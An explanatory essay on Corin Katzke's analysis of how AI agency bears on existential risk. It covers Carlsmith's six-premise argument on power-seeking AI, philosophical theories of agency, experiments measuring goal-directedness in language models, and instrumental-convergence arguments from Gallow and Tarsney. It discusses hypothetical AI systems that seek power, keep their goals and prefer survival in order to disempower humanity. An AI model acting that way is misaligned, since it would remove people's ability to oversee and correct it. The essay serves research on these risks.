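# Corin Katzke on how AI agency shapes existential risk

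## The question and the argument Katzke starts from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The debate is mostly about systems nobody has built yet. Researchers call AI transformative (TAI) if its effect on society would rival that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and superintelligent if it outperforms the best humans. They disagree about whether such systems will be agents, which roughly means systems that act on something like beliefs, desires and intentions. They also disagree about whether such agents would try to gain power their designers never meant them to have.

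Corin Katzke wrote about these disagreements in "Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk", published on 8 April 2024. His profile from a summer fellowship in law and policy, LawAI's *Corin Katzke*, lists a philosophy degree from Yale, a job at the Center for AI Safety and a place at Harvard Law School. He wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, a think tank on AI risk that had nine staff in 2024, according to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*. The post is a literature review with commentary. Katzke put no probabilities on his conclusions, and he asks readers to treat his analysis as speculative. He wanted to clarify the concepts first, then work out which strategies would make sense depending on which arguments turn out to be right.

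### Comparing strategies across several futures

That last step comes from a method Katzke had described two months earlier for Convergence Analysis. He started from the view that nobody predicts AI reliably. Experts disagree so widely that many of them must be wrong, and their answers shift with the wording of the question, as Grace and colleagues found in a large survey. Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past events, but the arrival of TAI has no obvious precedents. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found that predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic looked at a different set of questions and judged the site's predictions less harshly, but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute then had AI experts debate existential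 risks for months with "superforecasters", people with a strong record on other subjects. The experts began with much higher estimates of extinction risk from AI, and the two groups never converged.

Katzke concluded that planners should stop betting on a single predicted future and use scenario planning, which tests each strategy against several plausible futures. To build the scenarios he used "strategic parameters", a term he took from Matthijs Maas for features of the world that determine which interventions are necessary, viable or useful. Examples include the time left until TAI, the difficulty of making AI safe, and agency. A scenario is a combination of parameters with a value chosen for each.

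Katzke's example of a two-parameter grid crosses three timelines for AGI, from an article by Korinek, with three levels of safety difficulty, from the AI company Anthropic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses people in all cognitive domains.

| | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
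| Safety is of middling difficulty | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 |
| Safety is very hard or impossible | Scenario 7 | Scenario 8 | Scenario 9 |

Crossing the parameters matters because they interact. If safety turns out to be easy, TAI might do more good than harm, and a planner could reasonably prefer scenario 3 to scenario 2, even though 20 years of preparation sounds better than five when considered alone.

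The number of combinations in a grid grows quickly as parameters are added. Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at around four to six parameters. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield chose parameters with 486 possible combinations and ended up examining most of the parameters separately. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios with a computational method. That method relied on a survey of experts, so the result is only as good as expert forecasts, which Katzke distrusts. Working with two parameters at a time avoids this problem but requires holding everything else fixed.

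Scenario planning still requires forecasting, and Katzke never said otherwise. Few strategies work in every scenario in a grid, so a planner eventually has to decide which scenarios are more likely. Scenario planning helps by showing which forecasts matter. Other groups use scenarios in much the same way. CFG's *The future of AI* gives policy-makers five scenarios for stress-testing their policies, ranging from a new AI winter (a slump in the field) to an intelligence explosion.

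The research agenda Convergence Analysis published in spring 2024 focuses on scenarios in which TAI arrives within about ten years, because society would then have little time to adapt. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains how agency affects the time available. If TAI comes as a collection of tools, the pace of change depends on how fast people adopt them, whereas if it comes as powerful agents, the idea of "adoption" does not really apply and the pace depends on the agents' goals and capabilities.

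Katzke's view of this parameter seems to have changed a little. In the methods post, he gave the relationship between general intelligence and agency as an example of a rigid feature of the world, unlike the existence of international safety standards, which policy can change. In the agency post, he argues that developers have some say in whether their systems become agents.

### Why the agentic threat comes first

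Katzke sorts AI threats into four kinds, drawing on Hendrycks and colleagues and on Kilian and colleagues. Intentional threats come from people who use AI maliciously. Structural threats come from the situation developers and states are in, such as an arms race. Accidental threats arise when complex systems interact in ways nobody planned. Agentic threats come from AI systems whose goals differ from those of their operators.

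Katzke holds that the agentic kind presents the clearest cases of existential catastrophe, and perhaps the hardest ones to avoid. A massive cyberattack or an accidental "flash crash" in the markets could do enormous damage without directly threatening humanity's future. He says little more in defence of the ranking, but his main source, Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a fuller argument. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would be working against the people who want to contain it. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people step in. It is therefore much harder to see why people would fail to notice and fix the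 problem before it became existential.

This is a good reason to study agentic threats closely, but a weaker reason to set the others aside. As Katzke noted in the methods post, AI-generated misinformation would not end humanity, but it might leave society less able to cope with something that could. An accident might make society better able to cope by serving as a warning. The categories also overlap. In Carlsmith's argument, competition between developers, a structural cause, helps explain why anyone would deploy a dangerous agent.

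### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game.

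The argument then has six steps. Carlsmith gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps hold. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
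| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

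Premise 3 is the least intuitive. Carlsmith asks whether making a system safe is so much harder than making it superficially appealing that developers will be tempted by systems they should not use. Safe here means safe in the conditions the system would actually meet, not perfectly safe. He put the probability below 50% partly because developers can also limit what a system can do and where it operates, and because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release.

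Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Permanent loss of human control wouldn't automatically qualify, so premise 6 isn't true by definition. He therefore leaves a 5% chance that AI systems in charge would create a good future anyway.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Both numbers are now dated, and he never asked anyone to rely on them. With low and high guesses for each premise, the 2021 figure ranged from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also listed ways this kind of chain can mislead. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so every extra premise tends to push the total down. They also struggle to imagine properly that the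 earlier steps have already come true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises failed, so the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

Later work has not made such estimates better founded; Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is still no scientific way to determine the odds. But the six steps do help show where people disagree. For instance, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report and make their own forecasts, which Carlsmith presented in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

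### From six premises to two claims

Katzke wanted to examine agency without having to settle everything else in Carlsmith's argument, so he simplified it. He left premise 1, and the timing of TAI generally, to other work. He then assumed that the system performs all important tasks at a superhuman level, where Carlsmith had required only some. If a system like that sought power, Katzke reasons, it would succeed, and premises 4 to 6 would follow. He also assumed that a system better than any human at military, business and political strategy must be able to model power accurately in the real world. Strategic awareness then comes along with superintelligence and needs no premise of its own. Two claims remain:

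1. TAI will be agentic.
2. Agentic TAI systems will be power-seeking.

Katzke concedes that the assumption about tasks is not harmless. It excludes every system that is superhuman at some tasks and mediocre at others. Whether premises 4 and 5 hold for such a system depends on which tasks it is good at. A system that excels at hacking and persuasion poses a different risk from one that excels at predicting how proteins fold, even if both are agents and seek power.

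Uneven systems are also the kind people have to deal with now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", but he did not say all. AI also doesn't have to be superintelligent to be transformative. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effect on society, and argues that fairly narrow systems could have that effect. The "TAI" in Katzke's two claims is therefore narrower than the TAI his colleagues were planning for, so a conclusion about those claims may not apply to transformative systems with uneven abilities.

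The same assumption removes the chance to recover from mistakes. Carlsmith kept premise 4 at 65% partly because he expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that would give people a reason to act in time. He kept premise 5 at 40% partly because the world might still respond effectively even after a trillion dollars of damage. Premises 4 to 6 together lower his running total from 21% to 5%, and Katzke in effect treats all three as certain. That may be fair if one superintelligence faces unaided humans, but it is less obviously fair if people have superintelligent tools of their own. Katzke himself recommends, in one of the post's four closing scenarios, using such tools to build defences against superintelligent agents.

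The assumption about strategic awareness is easier to accept, but it blurs a distinction Carlsmith makes. His condition applies to the model of the world a system uses to make its own plans. A system might write excellent military strategy on request without ever applying that knowledge to its own situation. Carlsmith says of GPT-3, an early large language model, that even if a system of its type had a sophisticated enough model of the world, it would have to plan with that model to qualify. Katzke's assumption overlooks the possibility of a superintelligence that understands power but doesn't use that understanding in its plans.

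Katzke also narrows premise 3. Carlsmith compared two engineering problems, building a safe system and building a tempting one, whereas Katzke's second claim only predicts what agentic systems will do. The difficulty of alignment, meaning getting a system's goals to match what its designers intended, now matters to the argument only through its effect on the goals such systems are likely to end up with. Although both of Katzke's claims sound like yes-or-no matters, Katzke warns that agency and power-seeking come in degrees.

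He calls the result a very simple model. Its use is that it isolates three questions about agency, which he takes in this order:

1. What does it mean for a system to be an agent?
2. What about agency might generate power-seeking behaviour?
3. Should we expect TAI systems to be the kinds of agents that seek power?

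## Deciding whether a system is an agent, and of what kind

Katzke's first question covers both whether an AI system is an agent and, if it is, how rational it is and how complex its internal states are. Rationality and complexity matter because most agents pose no threat. Katzke assumes, for instance, that his dog does not intend to take over the world.

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that plan, but he warned that one of the more likely ways it could mislead was through vagueness about abstractions like planning and agency. Katzke therefore turned to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what happens to them.

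### Beliefs, desires and intentions

On the most widely accepted theory in that field, the causal theory, an event is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson gave the theory its best-known form in 1963. Suppose someone wants a soda, believes that putting money into a vending machine will produce one, and puts the money in because of that desire and belief. This counts as an action because the desire and belief give the person a reason to pay the machine, though not to damage it, and also cause the payment.

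Davidson needed the causal part because people have many reasons for their actions that don't cause them to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut, although he would also like a cream soda and believes the barber sells it. The trip would make sense given either desire. According to Davidson, only the haircut counts as Larry's reason because only the desire for a haircut caused him to go.

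Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that explaining action takes intentions as well as beliefs and desires. A person can want a soda and sensibly resist, perhaps to avoid sugar, but someone who intends to get a soda, never reconsiders and still doesn't get one has failed in some way. Intentions also stay in place until there is a reason to rethink them, which Bratman called inertia, and they lead to further intentions, such as bringing a wallet and finding a vending machine. Katzke adopts the resulting belief-desire-intention model, in which an intention causes the action, and beliefs, desires and other intentions cause the intention. Davidson later accepted that intentions could not be reduced to beliefs and desires.

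The model works as a checklist for AI systems. A system with a detailed model of the world and a way of ranking possible outcomes, but no way of choosing a course of action, would not be an agent on Katzke's account.

The causal theory has a well-known flaw. In one example, a guest wants to distract everyone at a party, believes that dropping a glass of wine would do it, and intends to drop one. The thought makes him so nervous that the glass slips from his hand. The right mental states caused the drop, but he didn't drop the glass intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some would repair the theory by requiring the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the movement would have changed if the circumstances had, or that the person guides it while it happens. There is still no standard solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of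 Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, and Katzke suspects there never will be.

Katzke sets the problem aside for a practical reason. If agency is a source of risk, it is better to call too many things agents than to miss one. The problem matters even less than he suggests, because the party example is about a single event. The nervous guest is still an agent, who forms intentions and usually carries them out. For a safety researcher to mistake a non-agent for an agent in the same way, the system would need beliefs, desires and intentions that only ever affected its behaviour by accident.

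By Katzke's own rule, the opposite mistake deserves more attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that some beings seem to have genuine agency without being capable of intentional action. If so, a checklist that requires intentions could miss a system that calls for caution. Treating a missing item as inconclusive would be safer.

### Looking inside a system or predicting what it does

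The checklist assumes what Katzke calls realism about agency, the view that internal structure makes something an agent. The main alternative is instrumentalism, which he takes from Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In Dennett's "intentional strategy", an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act rationally on them. On this view, a system is an agent if the strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

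The intentional strategy has to produce useful predictions. Anyone could credit a classroom lectern with a desire to stay still, but that only predicts what everyone already knew. The strategy is also not the only shortcut. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* explains, people can take a "design stance" towards a machine such as a computer and predict what it will do from the functions its makers gave it.

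Instrumentalism doesn't make agency a matter of taste, because an observer who never described systems in terms of beliefs and desires would miss real patterns. Dennett wrote that these patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*.

Katzke reads strong instrumentalism as implying that nobody can tell whether a system is an agent before watching it behave. He thinks the record of AI research counts against this. Engineers build agents on purpose, which they couldn't do if inspecting a system never revealed anything about how it would behave. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outcomes over others, they can inspect the reward function before deployment and see something that works roughly like a desire.

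This is a good argument against a claim about prediction that an instrumentalist need not make. Whether a song is catchy depends entirely on how listeners respond, yet songwriters still write catchy songs deliberately because they have learned what tends to work. Engineers could similarly learn which designs produce systems that the intentional strategy predicts well. The reward function is also a weaker example than it looks, because it usually belongs to the training process rather than to the finished system, which may end up pursuing something else.

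Despite this disagreement, Katzke's practical conclusion holds that developers can influence whether their systems become agents, and are not limited to reacting afterwards. The conclusion requires only dependable links between design and behaviour, which both camps can accept.

Katzke finds a weaker version of instrumentalism more plausible, on which nobody can be sure that a system won't be an agent until they have observed it. The intentional strategy works on animals, companies and software, whose inner workings have little in common. Except with reinforcement learning, people generally recognised the agent first and identified its beliefs and desires later. He therefore warns that advanced AI may behave like an agent before anyone understands why. This means that a design with no obvious place for goals is poor evidence that a system has none, though developers can still observe its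 behaviour in testing before release.

### When many systems make one agent

Philosophers built the causal theory around human beings, and an AI system might be organised very differently. Katzke looks to companies and states for a precedent. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an intentional agent: it has states that represent how things are, it has states that represent how it would like things to be, and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. These conditions don't require a brain, and Katzke notes that the third requires less than Bratman's intentions do.

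List argues that some groups meet these conditions literally. Economists explain what firms do, and political scientists what states do, by treating them as agents with goals. He reasons that if an explanation requires some property, that gives provisional grounds for believing the property is real. The argument covers only organised groups. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, and even workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a shared project remain separate agents.

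The same issue arises for large collections of AI systems. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) models advanced AI as a set of task-specific services. Drexler called it a mistake to assume that one "can (or should, or even must)" treat a group of rational AI agents as a single agent. His reasons were that there is no standard way to add up different agents' preferences, and that a user may want the parts to work against each other, with one system proposing actions and another criticising them.

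Katzke replies that Drexler conflates three claims. A group of agents can form one agent, but it doesn't have to. People sensibly treat a state or a company as an agent even though political parties fight and corporate departments compete for money. List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that the difficulty of adding up preferences is a reason to believe in group agents.

A committee of three shows why. Suppose its members agree to approve a device if and only if it is both safe and affordable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unsafe. Two members believe the device is safe and two believe it is affordable, but two vote to reject it. To be consistent, the committee can't adopt the majority view on every question. It needs some other procedure, which may give it a view that most of its members reject,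 and in that sense the group's attitudes are its own.

Katzke is right that conflict among the parts doesn't rule out a group agent. He doesn't claim to have shown that a collection of AI services would be one, and says it depends on how the collection is organised and what pressures shape it. Under List's criterion, translation, chess and accounting services that answer separate customers resemble the pedestrians. If a company gave the same services a common objective, a shared memory and a system that assigned them work, observers might soon be unable to explain the results without treating the whole as one agent, even if no single part had changed. Anyone applying Katzke's test therefore has to apply it to the assembled system as well as to its components.

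### How rational, and how complex

Katzke places anything that counts as an agent on two scales, the first of which is rationality. He takes three kinds of standards of rationality from List and Pettit, who hold that an agent must meet each to some minimal degree.

*Attitude-to-fact* standards require beliefs to be accurate. *Attitude-to-attitude* standards require an agent's mental states to fit together. An agent should not believe contradictions, and it should believe what follows from its other beliefs. Bratman's demands on planning also belong here. The agent should be able to carry out its whole plan if its beliefs are true, and it should fill in the necessary steps in time. *Attitude-to-action* standards require the agent to do what its attitudes support. It can fail by acting against the balance of its beliefs and desires. It can also fail by acting against an intention it has not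 reconsidered, even if its beliefs and desires favour the action.

Katzke adds a fourth standard, *fact-to-attitude*, which measures how far the world comes to match what the agent wants. It would be misleading as a direct measure of rationality, because a strong or lucky agent gets what it wants more often than a weak or unlucky one that reasons just as well. Katzke suggests using it mainly to judge the other standards. Consistency and accuracy are worth demanding because they usually help agents reach their goals.

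If rationality were the only measure of agency, a thermostat would rank above a person. A thermostat that registers the temperature correctly and keeps the room at the set level makes no mistakes, whereas every human being holds some false and contradictory beliefs. To avoid this result, Katzke introduces representational complexity, meaning how rich an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are. According to List and Pettit, a more complex agent has more ways to go wrong, and its behaviour is harder to explain without treating it as an agent. A complex agent can therefore be less rational than a simple one and still be more of an agent.

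Reasoning requires beliefs about propositions as well as about objects. An agent that can ask whether one of its own beliefs is true, or follows from another, can try to improve its own rationality. Planning requires complex intentions about the future that contain smaller intentions. Bratman thought that many animals have intentions but do not plan. Humans need plans to coordinate what they do over time because they have complicated goals and limited minds.

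### Three systems compared

Assessing a thermostat, a translation service and a current coding agent for agency gives quite different results. Drexler uses translation as an example of a bounded task, which ends once the system has produced the translated text. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Joyce Chai and Peter Railton (2025) describe current coding agents as systems that mostly receive their end goals from people but form their own sub-goals and plans.

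| | Thermostat | Translation service | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | One room's temperature | Languages and much of the world | The code, the tools, progress so far |
| Desires | One set temperature | A good translation of this text | The engineer's goal and its own sub-goals |
| Intentions | None beyond flipping a switch | None that must outlast the text | Plans with many steps |
| Does treating it as an agent help predict it? | Barely | A little | Yes |
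| Rationality | Almost faultless at one thing | High, within one task | Uneven |
| Complexity | Minimal | High in beliefs only | High throughout |

The thermostat passes the first stage only on a generous reading. If the room overheats, a mechanic will look for a loose wire, while someone using the intentional strategy has to ask why the thermostat now wants a warmer room. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett separates the two kinds of system by whether a single mechanism explains what they do. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many cues, and no single physical mechanism covers all of those cases and nothing else, but they can all be explained by saying that it wants food. A thermostat has one mechanism, which already explains everything it does. A coding agent is more like the animal, since it may search the files, run a test or read the documentation,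 and only the goal of fixing the bug connects these steps.

The translation service is the hardest case. Its beliefs might have to be as rich as any other system's, because good translation depends on knowing about the world, but its desires and intentions can stay very simple. Drexler's argument depends on this difference, since he holds that even superintelligent knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. A single score for complexity would hide the difference. Chai and Railton avoid this problem by describing each agent with a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning and learning.

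The same language model could run both the translation service and the coding agent. The two systems differ in their task, their tools and how long they keep working, so judging the model alone would do little to establish whether a system built on it is an agent, or what kind.

### Measuring agency in language models

Philosophers disagree about whether language models pass even the first stage. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals literally. Cappelen, with Josh Dever, has argued that current models are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Since 2025, several groups have tried to replace this debate with measurements.

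Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far a model uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a goal it has been given. Most earlier measures in AI simply looked at success, which confuses an agent that can't do something with one that doesn't try. Everitt and colleagues used this ratio instead:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − result of random choices)

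A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, if random choices would produce a 15 cm tower and the model could build a 17 cm tower by fully using its abilities, building a 16.5 cm tower would earn a score of 0.75.

The difficulty is estimating what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues gave each model tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks, then tested the component skills separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%, so an accurate estimate required repeated measurements. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers applied the errors from that test to the blocks in the tower task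 and simulated 10,000 times how tall a tower the model would have built with estimates that accurate. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build the towers despite random disruptions, or to do all of this together.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the tower task or the combined one, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but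 did not close the gap.

In Katzke's terms, the ratio measures attitude-to-action rationality, and it removes most of the effect of raw ability, which would distort a measure of fact-to-attitude rationality. Gemini's run is a clear example of failing to act on one's own judgement. But a low score could have another explanation, because Everitt and colleagues counted only the goal in the prompt, and developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stopped measuring for that reason would be rationally balancing two desires. The results are also old for the field, and they exclude models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies.

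The ratio also depends entirely on behaviour, so it cannot show what a model believed when it made a mistake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way across small grids with walls, and trained separate programs to read its internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map that placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions, on average. According to this map, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the recovered map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from mistaken beliefs about the grid. The researchers could also recover parts of the model's plan from its internal activity. Just before the model moved, they could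 predict its next step 66% of the time, against 25% by chance, but they rarely recovered five steps correctly.

This covers more of Katzke's scheme, including the accuracy of beliefs, the fit between beliefs and actions, and, in part, the complexity of both beliefs and plans. The model also showed something like a stray desire. When the researchers put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned the usual role of keys in games.

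The researchers could read a map from the model's internal activity, but they could not establish that the map guides its behaviour, as Davidson's theory requires of a belief. Editing the activity at a single layer of the network did not change the model's moves; only editing all layers at once did. This also supports Katzke's warning, since the model was clearly finding its way to goals before anyone could say which internal states were responsible.

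The same problem affects a proposal to regulate agency directly. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose reading three properties from a model's internal activity and adjusting them with "agency sliders". They have published no experimental results, and Arghal and colleagues found that reading a state is much easier than controlling it. Two of the properties fit Katzke's scheme fairly well. Goal persistence, or continuing towards a goal despite obstacles, resembles the inertia of Bratman's intentions, and preference rigidity is how stable a system's desires are across tasks. The third, independent operation, is how far a system proceeds without asking people for guidance. Chai and Railton include something similar, which they call autonomy. Katzke's two scales don't cover it, though two equally rational and complex agents could differ greatly in how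 often a person has the chance to stop them.

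## Deciding whether an agent would seek power

Arguments that an AI agent would seek power rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. They rarely assume that anyone built the agent to want power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An AI system that only wants to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires more resources, and the same is true of a system that only wants to make paperclips. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these five things, whatever they ultimately wanted.

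Katzke follows Carlsmith in treating power as the common feature of most of these means. He understands power roughly as having more options. In chess, a queen is more powerful than a bishop because it has more moves. But some options matter more than others, since a player with few pieces can still win by cornering the king.

### Four claims about power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow splits Bostrom's claim into two theses. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that having power, resources and so on would probably be useful to an agent. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Predicting what AI will do requires the second thesis, and Gallow denies that usefulness is enough to establish it. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because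 he values his time more than the money and might well fail anyway.

Katzke reports that an ideally rational agent would pursue power if power were useful to it, and that the two theses differ because real agents are not ideally rational. Gallow does not hold this view. A person can rationally decide not to try to become a billionaire. Katzke gets a different result because he includes in the value thesis the claim that pursuing power is rational, so the only question left is whether an imperfect agent would do the rational thing.

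It is clearer to keep all of these claims apart. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds one more, about how much power an agent would want. That makes four:

1. Having power would be useful to the agent.
2. Pursuing power would be rational for the agent, given the costs and risks.
3. The agent would actually pursue power.
4. The agent would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

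The correction matters because without it, Katzke's argument implies that an agent that would benefit from power but doesn't seek it must be making a mistake. The agent may instead have decided that the downsides of seeking power outweigh the benefits. Katzke assumes that a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to take power. This removes the risk of failure but not the other downsides, such as time away from its goal or damage to things it cares about.

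Some people have suggested to Gallow that these costs would shrink as intelligence grew. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can estimate the costs without assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems right about time and effort, but greater ability makes failure less likely whatever the agent wants.

Bostrom also considered the downsides of acquiring resources. He thought that agents with equally strong rivals might not find it worthwhile to expand, but that a superintelligence without rivals would have much more reason to, partly because it could acquire extra resources with very little effort. If this took no effort, even a system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check again and again that it had made 32.

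### What random desires would predict

Gallow tested the instrumental convergence thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. Nobody knows what Sia wants, so he treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. No outcome has a higher expected number than any other, and her number for one outcome gives no information about the rest. Sia is ideally rational, so she chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

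expected utility of an act = the sum, over all outcomes, of (her desire for the outcome × its probability if she performs the act)

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But if she has three or more to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be the one she most prefers. Gallow found three such biases.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose one act with a certain result or either of two gambles, each a coin toss between two other results. A gamble's value is the average of how much she desires its two possible results, so it tends to be less extreme than the value of a certain result. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she will choose the certain act about 37% of the time, compared with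 33% if there were no bias. This bias may even make an agent less likely to improve itself, because it can't easily predict what it will do once it is smarter.

She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. She could change her desires and get *a*, keep them and get *a*, or keep them and get *b*. If each of these three results is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires with probability 2/3.

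Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait, she sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, and she can wait until her favourite appears. She will take the first prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits on day one with probability 4/5. With 100 prizes, she would wait with probability 99%, so we could be almost certain of her first move without being able to predict which prize she will end up with.

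Another of Gallow's cases shows that waiting isn't always a way of seeking power, though the two look a lot alike. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play, even though an agent that plays five times has only a 40% chance of surviving. More choices don't necessarily mean more power over people either. Other people force decisions on an agent, so Sia might face fewer choices if she got rid of humanity.

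Gallow concluded that the three biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Even a real bias can predict very little. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

In the roulette case, playing offers more choices only because the safe option ends the game. Staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, so the case shows less than it seems to. Gallow had no natural way to say how often an AI system would face each kind of decision. Take or Wait also shows how a strong bias can arise. Any two complete plans, such as taking the second prize or taking the fifth, are equally likely to be the better one for Sia, but four of the five plans start with waiting. If the best plans for most goals started with acquiring resources,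 most random agents would acquire resources.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney examines when an agent would seek power. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities with which it can do so. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can do nothing and get much the same result as if it were dead. Money, energy and computing power also fit, to the extent that they are useful whatever the agent's goal.

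Real positions are rarely this easy to compare, as Tarsney admits, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. The comparison is even harder for an agent like Sia, who may care how an outcome came about. She may see calculating pi after a takeover as a different outcome from calculating pi without one. Tarsney avoids this problem by also comparing how wide a range of outcomes each position offers, regardless of which outcomes are in it. On one such definition, random agents still favour power.

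He also proved that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents would choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others. The table gives the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

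| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome and likes the other three equally | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes one outcome and dislikes the other three equally | 33% | 50% |

An agent whose goals are easy to satisfy should choose A, and one whose goals are hard to satisfy should choose B. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

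### Where an agent's goals come from

Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. This assumption is usually supported by the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, and gives no reason to think all goals are equally likely. Bostrom thought people might be able to predict a superintelligence's goals from what its designers wanted, if the designers were competent enough.

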